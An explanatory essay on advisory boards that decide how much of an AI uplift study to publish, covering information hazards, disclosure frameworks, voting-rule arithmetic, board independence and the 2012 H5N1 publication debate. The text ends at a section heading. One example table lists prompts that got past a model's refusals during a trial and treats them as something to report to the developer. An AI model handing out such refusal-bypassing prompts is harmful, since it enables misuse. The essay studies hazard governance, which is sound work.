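# Expert advisory boards for reviewing information hazards in AI uplift studies

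## Information hazards, uplift studies and the gap in ordinary research review

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, to measure how much the system changes their performance on a task. AI developers, governments and universities run such studies on everyday skills like programming and legal work. They also study dangerous skills, for instance by testing whether a chatbot helps an untrained person with steps towards a biological weapon. Developers and officials use the results when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

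Readers may learn something harmful from a full account of a dangerous study's methods, but without enough detail they can't judge whether the finding is sound. A 2026 proposal would have an independent advisory board of experts in the relevant field decide what to publish, in what detail and for whom. Research already goes through several kinds of review, so the case for a new board depends on what those reviews miss.

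### What makes information hazardous

The term "information hazard" comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The restriction to true information matters because people can correct harmful rumours and bad advice, but an accurate blueprint contains no errors to correct.

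Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of his types bear on uplift studies. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be enough for someone with the right tools to work out the rest. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can be enough to make others try it. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because drawing attention to them, even in a warning, makes people think about them.

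Attention hazards weaken the common argument that publication is acceptable because the material was already on the internet. Somebody who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, most of them useless, and an expert who points to the few promising ones saves them much of the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to hazardous material. Redacting one paragraph of a methods section, for example, shows readers where to look. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

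Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. The existence of such hazards therefore does not make secrecy the default.

### How an uplift study works

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen of the studies were randomized controlled trials, the design used in medicine to test drugs. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

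To take a harmless example, suppose an uplift study tests whether a chatbot helps beginners repair a mechanical clock. Researchers recruit 120 adults who have never opened one and randomly assign 60 to an AI group and 60 to a control group, so that dexterity and patience should be roughly even between the groups. Everyone gets an identical clock with the same faults, the same tools, four hours and ordinary web search, but only the AI group may use the chatbot. Two clockmakers then score each repair without knowing which group it came from, using a rubric that gives one point for each of ten steps.

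Say the control group averages 3.0 points and the AI group 4.5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

Here U is 4.5 / 3.0, or 1.5. But the researchers could equally count working clocks. If 6 of the 60 people in the control group (10%) and 15 of the 60 in the AI group (25%) build a working clock, U is 2.5 for the same experiment. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 15 percentage points is roughly 2 to 28 points. Someone told only that beginners were "two and a half times as likely to succeed" would not know that another measure gave 1.5, that only 25% of the AI group succeeded, or how uncertain the estimate is.

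If nobody in the control group succeeds and some AI users do, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite value as a sign that the AI has made people capable of something new. They also ask for a third condition in which the AI attempts the task alone, to show whether the human participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

The vocabulary of uplift studies is less settled than their design. The word "uplift" implies an improvement, though some trials find none. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for changes between one model version and the next. Readers who see "no uplift" in a summary therefore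 need to read the methods to know what kind of claim it is.

### What a write-up can give away

Most of the hazard is in those methods. Each part of an uplift study's write-up is useful to an honest reader and might also be useful to somebody planning harm.

| Part of the write-up | What a person planning harm could take from it | What an honest reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Which steps specialists think matter most | Whether the task resembles the real danger |
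| Scoring rubric | A checklist of what a correct attempt contains | Whether the scores measure skill or fluent writing |
| Transcripts | Useful answers, and the wording that drew them out of the model | How people actually used the AI |
| Participants' errors | The usual mistakes and, by implication, the fixes | Why people failed, and whether practice would have helped |
| The result itself | Whether the AI is worth using, and for which steps | The point of the study |

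The rubric may be the worst of these. To score the repairs fairly, the clockmakers have to write down the steps of a correct repair, which makes the rubric a repair manual. In a weapons-related study, the rubric would be a data hazard that specialists had written and checked.

Lists of errors are more hazardous than they look. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) note in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that a would-be attacker needs tacit knowledge as well as a plan. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and a careful tally of where sixty novices went wrong records some of it. The study's result poses a different problem because it can be an idea hazard, meaning that the idea is dangerous even without technical detail. The only way to remove that hazard is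 to leave the finding out of the report.

Researchers reduce the danger by setting a safe proxy task, which requires similar skills but does not create the harmful product. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a test procedure has to be representative of one that somebody would use under a reasonable threat model. To persuade a sceptical reader that a harmless procedure meets this standard, researchers must say something about the dangerous one, so the proxy removes only part of the danger.

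### Why the existing checks miss it

A university study with human participants usually goes first to an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that protects those participants. Before approving a study, the IRB must weigh risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, under US federal regulations (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). Under the same provision, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as research risks within its responsibility.

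An IRB therefore counts the value of the knowledge in a study's favour, but does not count the harm that others might later do with it. The rule has a reasonable motive. The regulation's example of an excluded effect is influence on public policy, and a board that could weigh that influence might block research because its members disliked the findings' policy implications. In a weapons-related uplift study, however, the exclusion means that an IRB can ask whether the volunteers are safe and have given informed consent, but should not consider whether the scoring rubric would help someone outside the study cause harm.

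The membership and timing of IRB review would suit the job poorly even without that sentence. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. It may invite specialists, but they cannot vote. Unless the board decides otherwise, its continuing review ends once only data analysis remains, which is about when the researchers start deciding what to publish. Some studies don't need to go to an IRB at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that research without federal funding may not require formal review, though it recommends seeking one for legitimacy.

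Peer review comes even later, when the rubric and transcripts already exist, many people may have copies, and the researchers may have posted a preprint. Editors choose referees who can judge whether the science is sound, but a statistician's skill at spotting a biased sample, for example, doesn't help them judge what a terrorist still needs.

The emerging standards for these trials also encourage openness. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers journal reviewers a rubric covering four kinds of validity plus transparency, and at the second of its four transparency levels, authors deposit their materials where others can reuse them. This is good advice for a trial of coding assistants, but a referee who applied it strictly to a bioweapons trial would be asking for the hazardous appendix. Much uplift work is also never peer reviewed. Three of the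 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and developers often report their own trials in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a model.

The rules on dual-use biology, which is work that can serve both beneficial purposes and serious harm, come closest to filling this gap because they address what someone else might do with a finding. But they were developed around laboratory work. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the US rules as of October 2025. One category of oversight applied when a project used an agent on a federal list and its investigators could reasonably expect one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily. Another covered pathogens with pandemic potential. Both applied only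 to federally funded research. Atanda and colleagues, who work at RAND, wrote their own disclosure procedure because RAND had to make decisions about a wider set of hazards, including AI in biology.

The US government has since changed its rules. On 28 July 2026 the director of the National Institutes of Health announced a government-wide Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, as Salgado reported in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (2026). The policy appears to cover all pathogens instead of a fixed list, and it bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, as the Society of Environmental Journalists relayed in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed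 Reviews* (2026).

The new policy might well cover an uplift study in which volunteers handle pathogens on a federal grant, but it probably wouldn't cover a company that pays volunteers to draft plans on a laptop, because that work involves no pathogens or federal grant. The administration wants to extend oversight to privately funded research, but Huxiu notes that this would take an act of Congress.

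### Harm from disclosure, and the price of silence

Whoever makes the decision has to weigh two risks against each other. One is that publication helps somebody do harm. Atanda and colleagues give the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. By their account, the group copied methods from peer-reviewed articles and set up a rudimentary laboratory, but no large-scale attack followed. The episode is decent evidence that some people search published research for ways to do harm and that peer review does not stop them, but it is weaker evidence that papers alone are enough to carry out such an attack.

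Secrecy also harms everyone who needs to rely on the study. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that from developers' published reports it is often "very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a long planning exercise. These details can determine the result. A trial that gives people one hour with a chatbot that refuses half their questions will probably show little uplift, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot distinguish it from a trial that gave them a month with the safeguards off. If a developer then releases a model based on that conclusion, the secrecy itself creates danger.

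*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a study without transparency and sharing is "in effect, a black box". It also cites evidence that open work needs checking. In the social and behavioural sciences, only 34% of reanalyses closely matched the original estimates, although 74% reached the same broad conclusion. In fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contained coding errors of some importance, which outsiders could find because they had the files.

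Withholding the method of an uplift study is only partly a cautious choice. It leaves the team free to publish later, whereas publication can't be undone, but models change within months and people grow more used to them. If the method is published two years late, nobody can repeat the experiment under the same conditions. As a partial solution, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes keep a secure registry where researchers lodge their plans before collecting data and independent reviewers check the methods confidentially. This would catch a badly designed trial but wouldn't settle how much the public gets to read.

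The people closest to a study are also not well placed to decide how much of it to publish. A developer may gain commercially when outsiders cannot scrutinize its evaluation, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards, with no procedure for deciding who may invoke it, could become "a cover for selective opacity". Academics tend to favor publication because their careers depend on it. Bostrom wrote that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that scholars are very likely to overrate the case for promoting their own field. One response he sketched was to bring less prejudiced outsiders into decisions about which knowledge to promote and which to withhold.

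## The 2026 proposal for expert advisory boards, and how a board could decide

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) devote one paragraph to an interviewee's proposal to bring outsiders of this kind into decisions about uplift studies. The paper revises the interview study for which they approached 53 researchers and spoke to 16.

### One interviewee's suggestion

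The interviewee, whom Paskov and colleagues call Expert A, works at an independent research institution. For studies that raise security or proprietary concerns, Expert A wanted "structured, deliberate consultation with relevant communities through advisory boards" whose members would include domain and scientific experts. For example, researchers who test AI on medical tasks could draw on a consensus among medical experts, and those who test it on bioterrorism tasks on a consensus among national security advisors. The board would review information hazards independently, and the science would stay open where appropriate.

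The same paragraph links the boards to tiered access, which means releasing different levels of detail to different audiences. The interviewees saw documentation as a matter of how much detail to give and to whom, so a team need not choose between full openness and secrecy. For instance, the public might read the results and a general account of the task, while a government institute reads the full protocol. Paskov and colleagues cite one precedent, an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, announced in March 2025. An agreement of that kind offers little guidance on how a university researcher could access restricted material.

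The boards have little support so far. Paskov and colleagues write that they list solutions to illustrate where action might help, without advocating any particular one. Companies would have to submit their drafts to a board and officials would probably sit on one, but the interviews included only one person from an AI company and one from government, so they provide almost no evidence of whether either group would cooperate. The problem itself is better documented, since three of the 16 studies will probably stay unpublished. Domain experts already belonged to 12 of the 16 research teams, which suggests that for most teams, being too close to their own study is a bigger problem than lacking expertise.

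RAND published the earlier version on 19 March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. Its summary is about methodological problems and names two solutions, standardized task libraries and "versioned evaluation infrastructure", which would give researchers access to a fixed version of a model. In the 26 May revision, the researchers added governance to the title and tiered access to the policy discussion. They say uplift evidence can't be used effectively without rigorous documentation and, where relevant, tiered access. They don't mention boards by name in that discussion or in the conclusion, which lists four other solutions.

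Paskov and colleagues leave much of the board's design open. They do not specify who would appoint the members, who would pay them, or whether a team could publish against the board's advice. "Consensus" could mean that all members agree or that most do, and under simple assumptions this choice changes how often hazardous material gets out by a factor of several hundred. "National security advisors" could include both serving officials who read classified intelligence and retired diplomats who have never worked with a pathogen.

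### A board that advises before the experiment

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had already suggested an advisory board for uplift studies, but for a different purpose, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. It was written for automated tests, but has an appendix on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run some. In the appendix, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers submit their plans to an IRB and create an expert advisory board "for consultation during planning and implementation of the study". The recommendation is in a passage on safety and ethics, which singles out wet-lab tasks because volunteers might injure themselves.

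That board would finish at about the time Expert A's board would start. For the write-up, McCaslin and colleagues advise evaluators to disclose as much about the task as is feasible and advisable given the information hazards, and let the evaluators judge what is advisable.

One board could both review the study plan and decide on publication. Members who join at the planning stage can prevent some hazards, perhaps by persuading the team to choose a stand-in that less closely resembles the dangerous procedure, or to keep the sensitive part of the rubric in a separate file. They would also know the material well by the time a draft arrived. But a member who approved a task may be reluctant to conclude later that describing it is dangerous. Adding two or three new members for the publication decision would help, though it would also slow the board down.

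### What a board would ask about each item

Neither proposal comes with a list of questions for the members. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a disclosure procedure that Atanda and colleagues wrote for RAND, could supply one. Researchers fill in two forms. The first has 10 questions, takes under half an hour and accompanies the project proposal. The second has 16 questions, takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. Researchers complete both again at the end of the project, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

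On the first form, researchers consider whether the project might uncover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing one worse. If the answer is yes or maybe, they describe the information, who could exploit it, the harm it could do and how severe that harm would be. They also describe what society would lose without the information, including any defence against that harm. The second form covers how novel and accessible the information is, how likely misuse is, and whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to a culprit.

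Likelihood and consequence each receive a score from 1 to 5, averaged across several questions. A five-by-five grid then maps the two scores to one of four risk groups. Low-risk work proceeds without restriction. In the intermediate group, researchers publish their results without hazardous parts such as the methodology or sensitive datasets. High-risk results go only to selected people who need to know them, and critical-risk research does not go ahead. In an example from Atanda and colleagues, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence falls in the intermediate group.

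The grid is weakest on unlikely catastrophes, which are the main worry in bioterrorism. Atanda and colleagues warn that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall into the same band. If misuse would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths are 10 at the first probability and 1,000 at the second. For such events they recommend especially careful judgement, possibly with a direct calculation of expected harm. Averaging can also hide a warning. Likelihood answers of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four answers of 2, even though the 5 means that something is almost certain.

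Removing the methodology, the remedy for intermediate risk, also works poorly for uplift studies. A biology paper may still be useful without its methodology, but an uplift figure means very little without one. A board would do better to ask the same questions about each part of a draft separately.

Suppose a university team has finished a trial in which 80 untrained volunteers attempted a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for one step towards a biological weapon. Half of them could use a chatbot, and that half succeeded more often. The team sends its draft to a board, which might decide as follows.

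| Item in the draft | What the board would weigh | Plausible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, time allowed, control conditions | No use to an attacker, and essential for interpreting the result | Publish |
| Overall success rates, with their uncertainty | A hint that chatbots help, but also the evidence officials need | Publish |
| Success rates for each step | A guide to where AI helps and where novices still get stuck | Publish broad groups of steps; give the full breakdown to vetted researchers |
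| Argument that the stand-in is realistic | An account of what matters in the dangerous procedure | Publish a general statement; give the full argument to specialists |
| Scoring rubric | Mostly textbook facts, in a newly useful selection and order | Vetted researchers only |
| Prompts that got past the model's refusals | New, and usable by anyone until the developer fixes the weakness | Tell the developer at once; reconsider after the fix |
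| Log of common mistakes and their remedies | Practical knowledge that textbooks lack | A government institute, or nobody |
| Individual scores and analysis code, with step names removed | Little use to an attacker, and valuable for checking the statistics | Publish |

The overall success rates are an idea hazard, but a board would probably release them because governments need such numbers to set policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a real laboratory trial. They predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

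The rubric is harder to decide. If the board gave it 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, as in Atanda and colleagues' example, the team would publish the paper and hold back only the rubric. The grid fails for the log of mistakes, because misuse is improbable but the consequences could be enormous. Members would have to estimate the probability directly and debate it. Unlike the other two, the prompts stop being dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness, so the decision about them needs a review date.

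After deciding on the items, the board has to read the remaining text as a whole. If the public data lists the steps by number and a footnote in the methods names them in the same order, for example, anyone could rebuild the breakdown that the board meant to restrict. Information in restricted tiers can also leak. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if it is shared on a need-to-know basis.

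### What different voting rules do

Members will disagree about some items, and teams with similar material may disagree about whether to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which several people who want the common good can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgement, someone will take the step more often than is optimal, because only one person needs to overrate its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins by comparing this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because all the other bidders valued the item less. As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone in such cases.

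The effect can be large. Suppose five teams hold the same hazardous rubric, each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe, and their errors are independent. If any team may publish, the rubric stays private only when all five judge correctly. The probability that it gets out is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If the five instead decide together by majority, the rubric gets out only when at least three are wrong:

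10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The risk falls from 41% to 0.9%. A board could go further and let any member veto publication. A hazardous item would then be published only if all five members misjudged it, which would happen once in 100,000 cases. But the veto would also block safe items. If each member has a 10% chance of judging a safe item hazardous, at least one of the five would object to 41% of safe items.

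These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the experts' errors are independent. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that all five reach the same judgment half the time and judge independently the other half. The majority then releases a hazardous item with probability 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.86%, or about 5.4%, roughly six times the earlier figure.

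| Votes needed to publish | Hazardous items released, independent errors | Safe items blocked, independent errors | Hazardous items released, errors shared half the time | Safe items blocked, errors shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% | 25% | 5.0% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% | 25% |

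When board members share errors, the board releases at least 5% of hazardous items under every rule in the table. Such a board would gain more from replacing two members with people who think differently than from requiring more votes.

The choice of rule should also depend on the stakes. Suppose one item in 20 is hazardous. Requiring four votes instead of three does less harm overall only if releasing a hazardous item is at least about 170 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Requiring five votes instead of four does less harm only if the ratio is above about 14,000. Both thresholds stay the same if members share errors half the time, because the rule makes no difference when everyone judges alike. A board that reviews studies of ordinary medical advice would rarely face ratios this high, so a simple majority should be enough. For details that could help somebody start an epidemic, even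 a ratio of 14,000 is not absurd. Expert A's two examples may therefore need different definitions of consensus.

The curse can also return if each team has its own board. If the five teams each appoint a five-member board that decides by majority, the chance that at least one board releases the rubric is about 4.2%, compared with 0.9% for a single board that decides for everyone. This assumes that all 25 members err independently, which is optimistic in a small field. The difference supports the view of Paskov and colleagues, who count advisory boards with tiered access among the solutions that depend on coordination across the field.

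*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle of conformity itself, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. People who acted against the consensus of their time have often turned out to be right. The objection is strong against a board that could suppress an entire finding, since other scientists could then neither confirm nor refute it. It is weaker against a board that withholds a rubric but lets the team publish its conclusion, however unwelcome.

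### Reaching agreement in rounds

Unlike a simple vote, the Delphi method gives members a structured chance to change their minds before the board decides. Each member answers the same questions alone and gives reasons. A facilitator collects the answers, removes the names and sends everyone a summary, and the members then answer again. They stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when their answers agree closely enough by a measure they chose beforehand. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior virologist can disagree with a famous one without having to do so in person.

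Suppose five board members rate how much a rubric would help an untrained attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and define consensus as at least four ratings within one point of the median. The first-round ratings are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. Only three ratings are within one point of the median of 2, so the board has no consensus. The member who gave a 5 explains that one line of the rubric contains a detail missing from the textbooks. In the second round the ratings are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, all within one point of the new median of 4, and the board restricts the rubric. If the board had taken a majority vote after the first round, it would probably have released the rubric.

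McCaslin and colleagues use invented passages to show developers what good reporting looks like. In one, eight biosecurity experts use a three-round modified Delphi process to agree on which test scores should cause concern. In another, a panel of three outside experts splits 2–1 over how risky a model is. The panel calls the minority's concerns "technically sound and requiring some redress", and the company keeps the majority's rating but adds monitoring and an earlier re-evaluation. Both passages concern a model's risk level, but a board deciding on publication could record its dissents in the same way.

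Agreement after several rounds is weaker evidence than it appears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of the laboratory trial, respondents learned the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and the range of their forecasts of biological risk then narrowed notably. Because they saw both, it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the results and how much to their peers. The majority rule's low error rate also depends on members' independence, which they lose when they influence one another. A board that uses Delphi should therefore keep the first-round answers, the only ones members gave before seeing the others' views.

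### When experts disagree, or are wrong together

Expert A's proposal assumes that the relevant experts can reach a consensus. They sometimes can't, as when a US government advisory board split over a bird flu paper in 2012. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, notes that groups of human experts disagree so much about AI risk that even a baseline built from their estimates is uncertain.

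In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

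Similar medians don't prove that people agree. The median could be 0.3% because nearly everyone said 0.3%, or because half the group said 0.01% and most of the rest said 5%, with a few people in between. A board of five drawn from a group split this way could easily deadlock.

Members who agree about an item may also disagree about releasing it because they expect different safeguards. The median expert in the survey put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A member who expects such laws has reason to worry less about releasing a rubric than one who doesn't.

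Most of the survey's participants also shared an error. They did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A board drawn from these experts could have agreed unanimously that a chatbot would be unable to fill the gaps in a partly redacted protocol, and no voting rule or series of Delphi rounds would have revealed the mistake.

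One argument for the proposal is that a board would face narrower questions than the survey's respondents did. A virologist can check whether a rubric contains a detail missing from the textbooks, but nobody can check the annual probability of an epidemic. Seating people who follow the capabilities of current models alongside the biologists might help a board avoid a similar timing error. Superforecasters might also be useful, since they predicted the results of the laboratory trial more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested forecasters as a partial substitute for domain experts, who are scarce. They left open whether forecasters can judge how much an AI capability helps with a specific step of an attack, which is close to the question a board would face.

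Regular review would limit the damage from errors that remain. A board can restrict an item for six months and look again when a stronger model comes out, but it cannot restrict an item it has already released. Members who are unsure how fast AI is improving therefore have a reason to start with the stricter option.

### Who chooses the members

The review board in Atanda and colleagues' framework is called independent, but the organization's leadership convenes it, and only for cases that look novel, severe or hard to decide. The board's members come from inside and outside the organization, and they advise the leadership, which makes the decision. This is reasonable for a research institute that wants a second opinion on its own work, but an AI developer that adopted it could choose when to consult the board, whom to appoint and whether to follow its advice.

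A few captive members, who always vote as the developer wishes, can change a board's decision. Suppose a developer wants to withhold a safe but embarrassing result, and each honest member again has a 10% chance of judging it hazardous. On a five-member board with majority rule, the developer succeeds 0.9% of the time if every member is honest, 5.2% if one is captive, and 27% if two are, because each captive vote reduces the number of honest members who must be mistaken. Under a veto rule, one captive member can withhold any result. The veto rule therefore protects best against dangerous releases but also gives a biased appointer the most power.

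Outright capture is probably rarer than ordinary conflicts of interest. A virologist may consult for the developer or hope to. A biosecurity researcher's funding may depend on public concern about the threat. Security officials can expect blame if a published detail contributes to an attack, but hardly anyone will blame them for withholding a table. An all-government board might therefore withhold too much even if it is fully independent of the developer.

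The field is small, so a board that excluded everyone with a professional tie to the team under review might struggle to fill its seats. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small", and when the researchers asked for further names, people often suggested someone already on the list. The literature shows the same overlap, though none of this suggests misconduct. Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe co-wrote both STREAM and the survey of biology experts, and STREAM's acknowledgements include three of the researchers who later published Expert A's proposal.

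The simplest remedy is for someone other than the developer, such as a funder or a scientific academy, to appoint the members. That body could keep one pool of vetted experts for the whole field and draw five by lot for each study. Developers could object to a particular person for a stated reason, such as working for a competitor, but could not name a replacement. Members would declare their ties publicly and step aside if those ties are close. A common pool would also reduce the problem of five separate boards judging the same material.

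Independent board members still achieve little if a developer can ignore them. Expert B, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, noted that contracts can secure researchers' right to publish, though getting such terms depends on the researchers' bargaining power. A contract signed before the trial could likewise commit both sides to follow the board's decision, or to publish its advice and explain any departure from it. Both sides must commit before the results are in, because afterwards each will know which decision suits it.

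Outsiders also need a way to check the board. Atanda and colleagues recommend that institutions consider publishing anonymized case summaries or overall statistics on their reviews. For uplift studies, the most useful statistic would be how often a board restricted results that made the developer look bad, compared with results that made it look good. If the board restricted most of the unfavorable results but few of the favorable ones, readers would have reason to be suspicious, and they wouldn't need to see any hazardous details to notice the pattern.

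## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers of 2011–2012

The United States already has a standing board of outside experts on hazardous biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In late 2011 the government asked the board whether two journals should publish studies of bird flu. The board advised the journals to leave out key details, then reversed its advice about three months later. Its members also recorded their reasons and disagreements, which makes this the best-documented case of experts deciding whether dual-use research should be published.

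### A board that could only advise

The idea of a national biosecurity board gained support after the anthrax letters of 2001. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink recommended reviewing certain "experiments of concern" and creating a national board to advise on them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first met on 30 June 2005.

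The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs the board's office. Under the charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members for terms of up to four years. Their fields range from virology and plant health to law enforcement, intelligence and scientific publishing. At least eight government departments and offices, including Defense, State and the Director of National Intelligence, send non-voting representatives. The NSABB includes both doctors and security specialists, unlike the boards in Expert A's examples, each of which drew its members from a single field.

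The board can only give advice. NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012) reports that its advice in the bird flu case went to the NIH director and the health secretary, and that the health department then consulted the rest of the government. Even then, the government could only make a request, because the journals were private and the research was unclassified. One of the two research teams worked in the Netherlands, where US secrecy rules largely didn't apply.

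The charter gives NIH more influence than the word "independent" suggests. An NIH employee calls the board's meetings, approves their agendas and can adjourn them. NIH organized the review of both bird flu studies and had also funded them.

### From redaction to full publication

By early 2012, health authorities knew of about 600 people who had been infected with the H5N1 strain of bird flu. More than half of them had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin tested whether it could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Both groups found that it could in ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

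The board reviewed the manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. Its members thought the main finding was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 had this capacity. But they feared the details would let someone else make such a virus. In December they unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the information needed to repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, they accepted the idea hazard (the news that such a virus was possible) and tried to contain the data hazard (the details needed to make it).

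The board had never advised anyone to withhold results. In 2005 it had supported the publication of work on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in *mBio*, explains that this time the board judged that the research's potential harm outweighed its benefits. The government endorsed the advice and passed it to the research teams and the journals.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this type, to give governments and scientists time to discuss them. The pause lasted a year. It prevented new hazards during the debate but had no effect on the two finished manuscripts.

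In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them from influenza research and public health. They heard the teams' unpublished data, and most concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay. The United States did not join that majority. Its representative, Anthony Fauci, told the *New York Times* that the outcome was "not unanimous, but a very strong consensus" (reproduced on the blog emptywheel).

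The Geneva group and the NSABB reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same research within about two months. Part of the difference came from the new data, but the two groups also had different members. The flu specialists in Geneva could readily see how they would use the results, while the NSABB included people whose job was to think about attackers. Anyone who appoints a board for an uplift study also has to decide which kinds of experts to include, and that decision may settle much of the outcome before the review begins.

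Both teams then revised their manuscripts, and the government called the NSABB back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The members read the new versions, questioned the researchers, heard new, non-public epidemiological information, and received a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

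The twelve approved Fouchier's text subject to changes. They asked for scientific clarifications and wanted him to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. Twelve votes out of 18 is two-thirds, so the paper would have failed under a rule that required four votes in five.

The health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

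### What changed the members' minds

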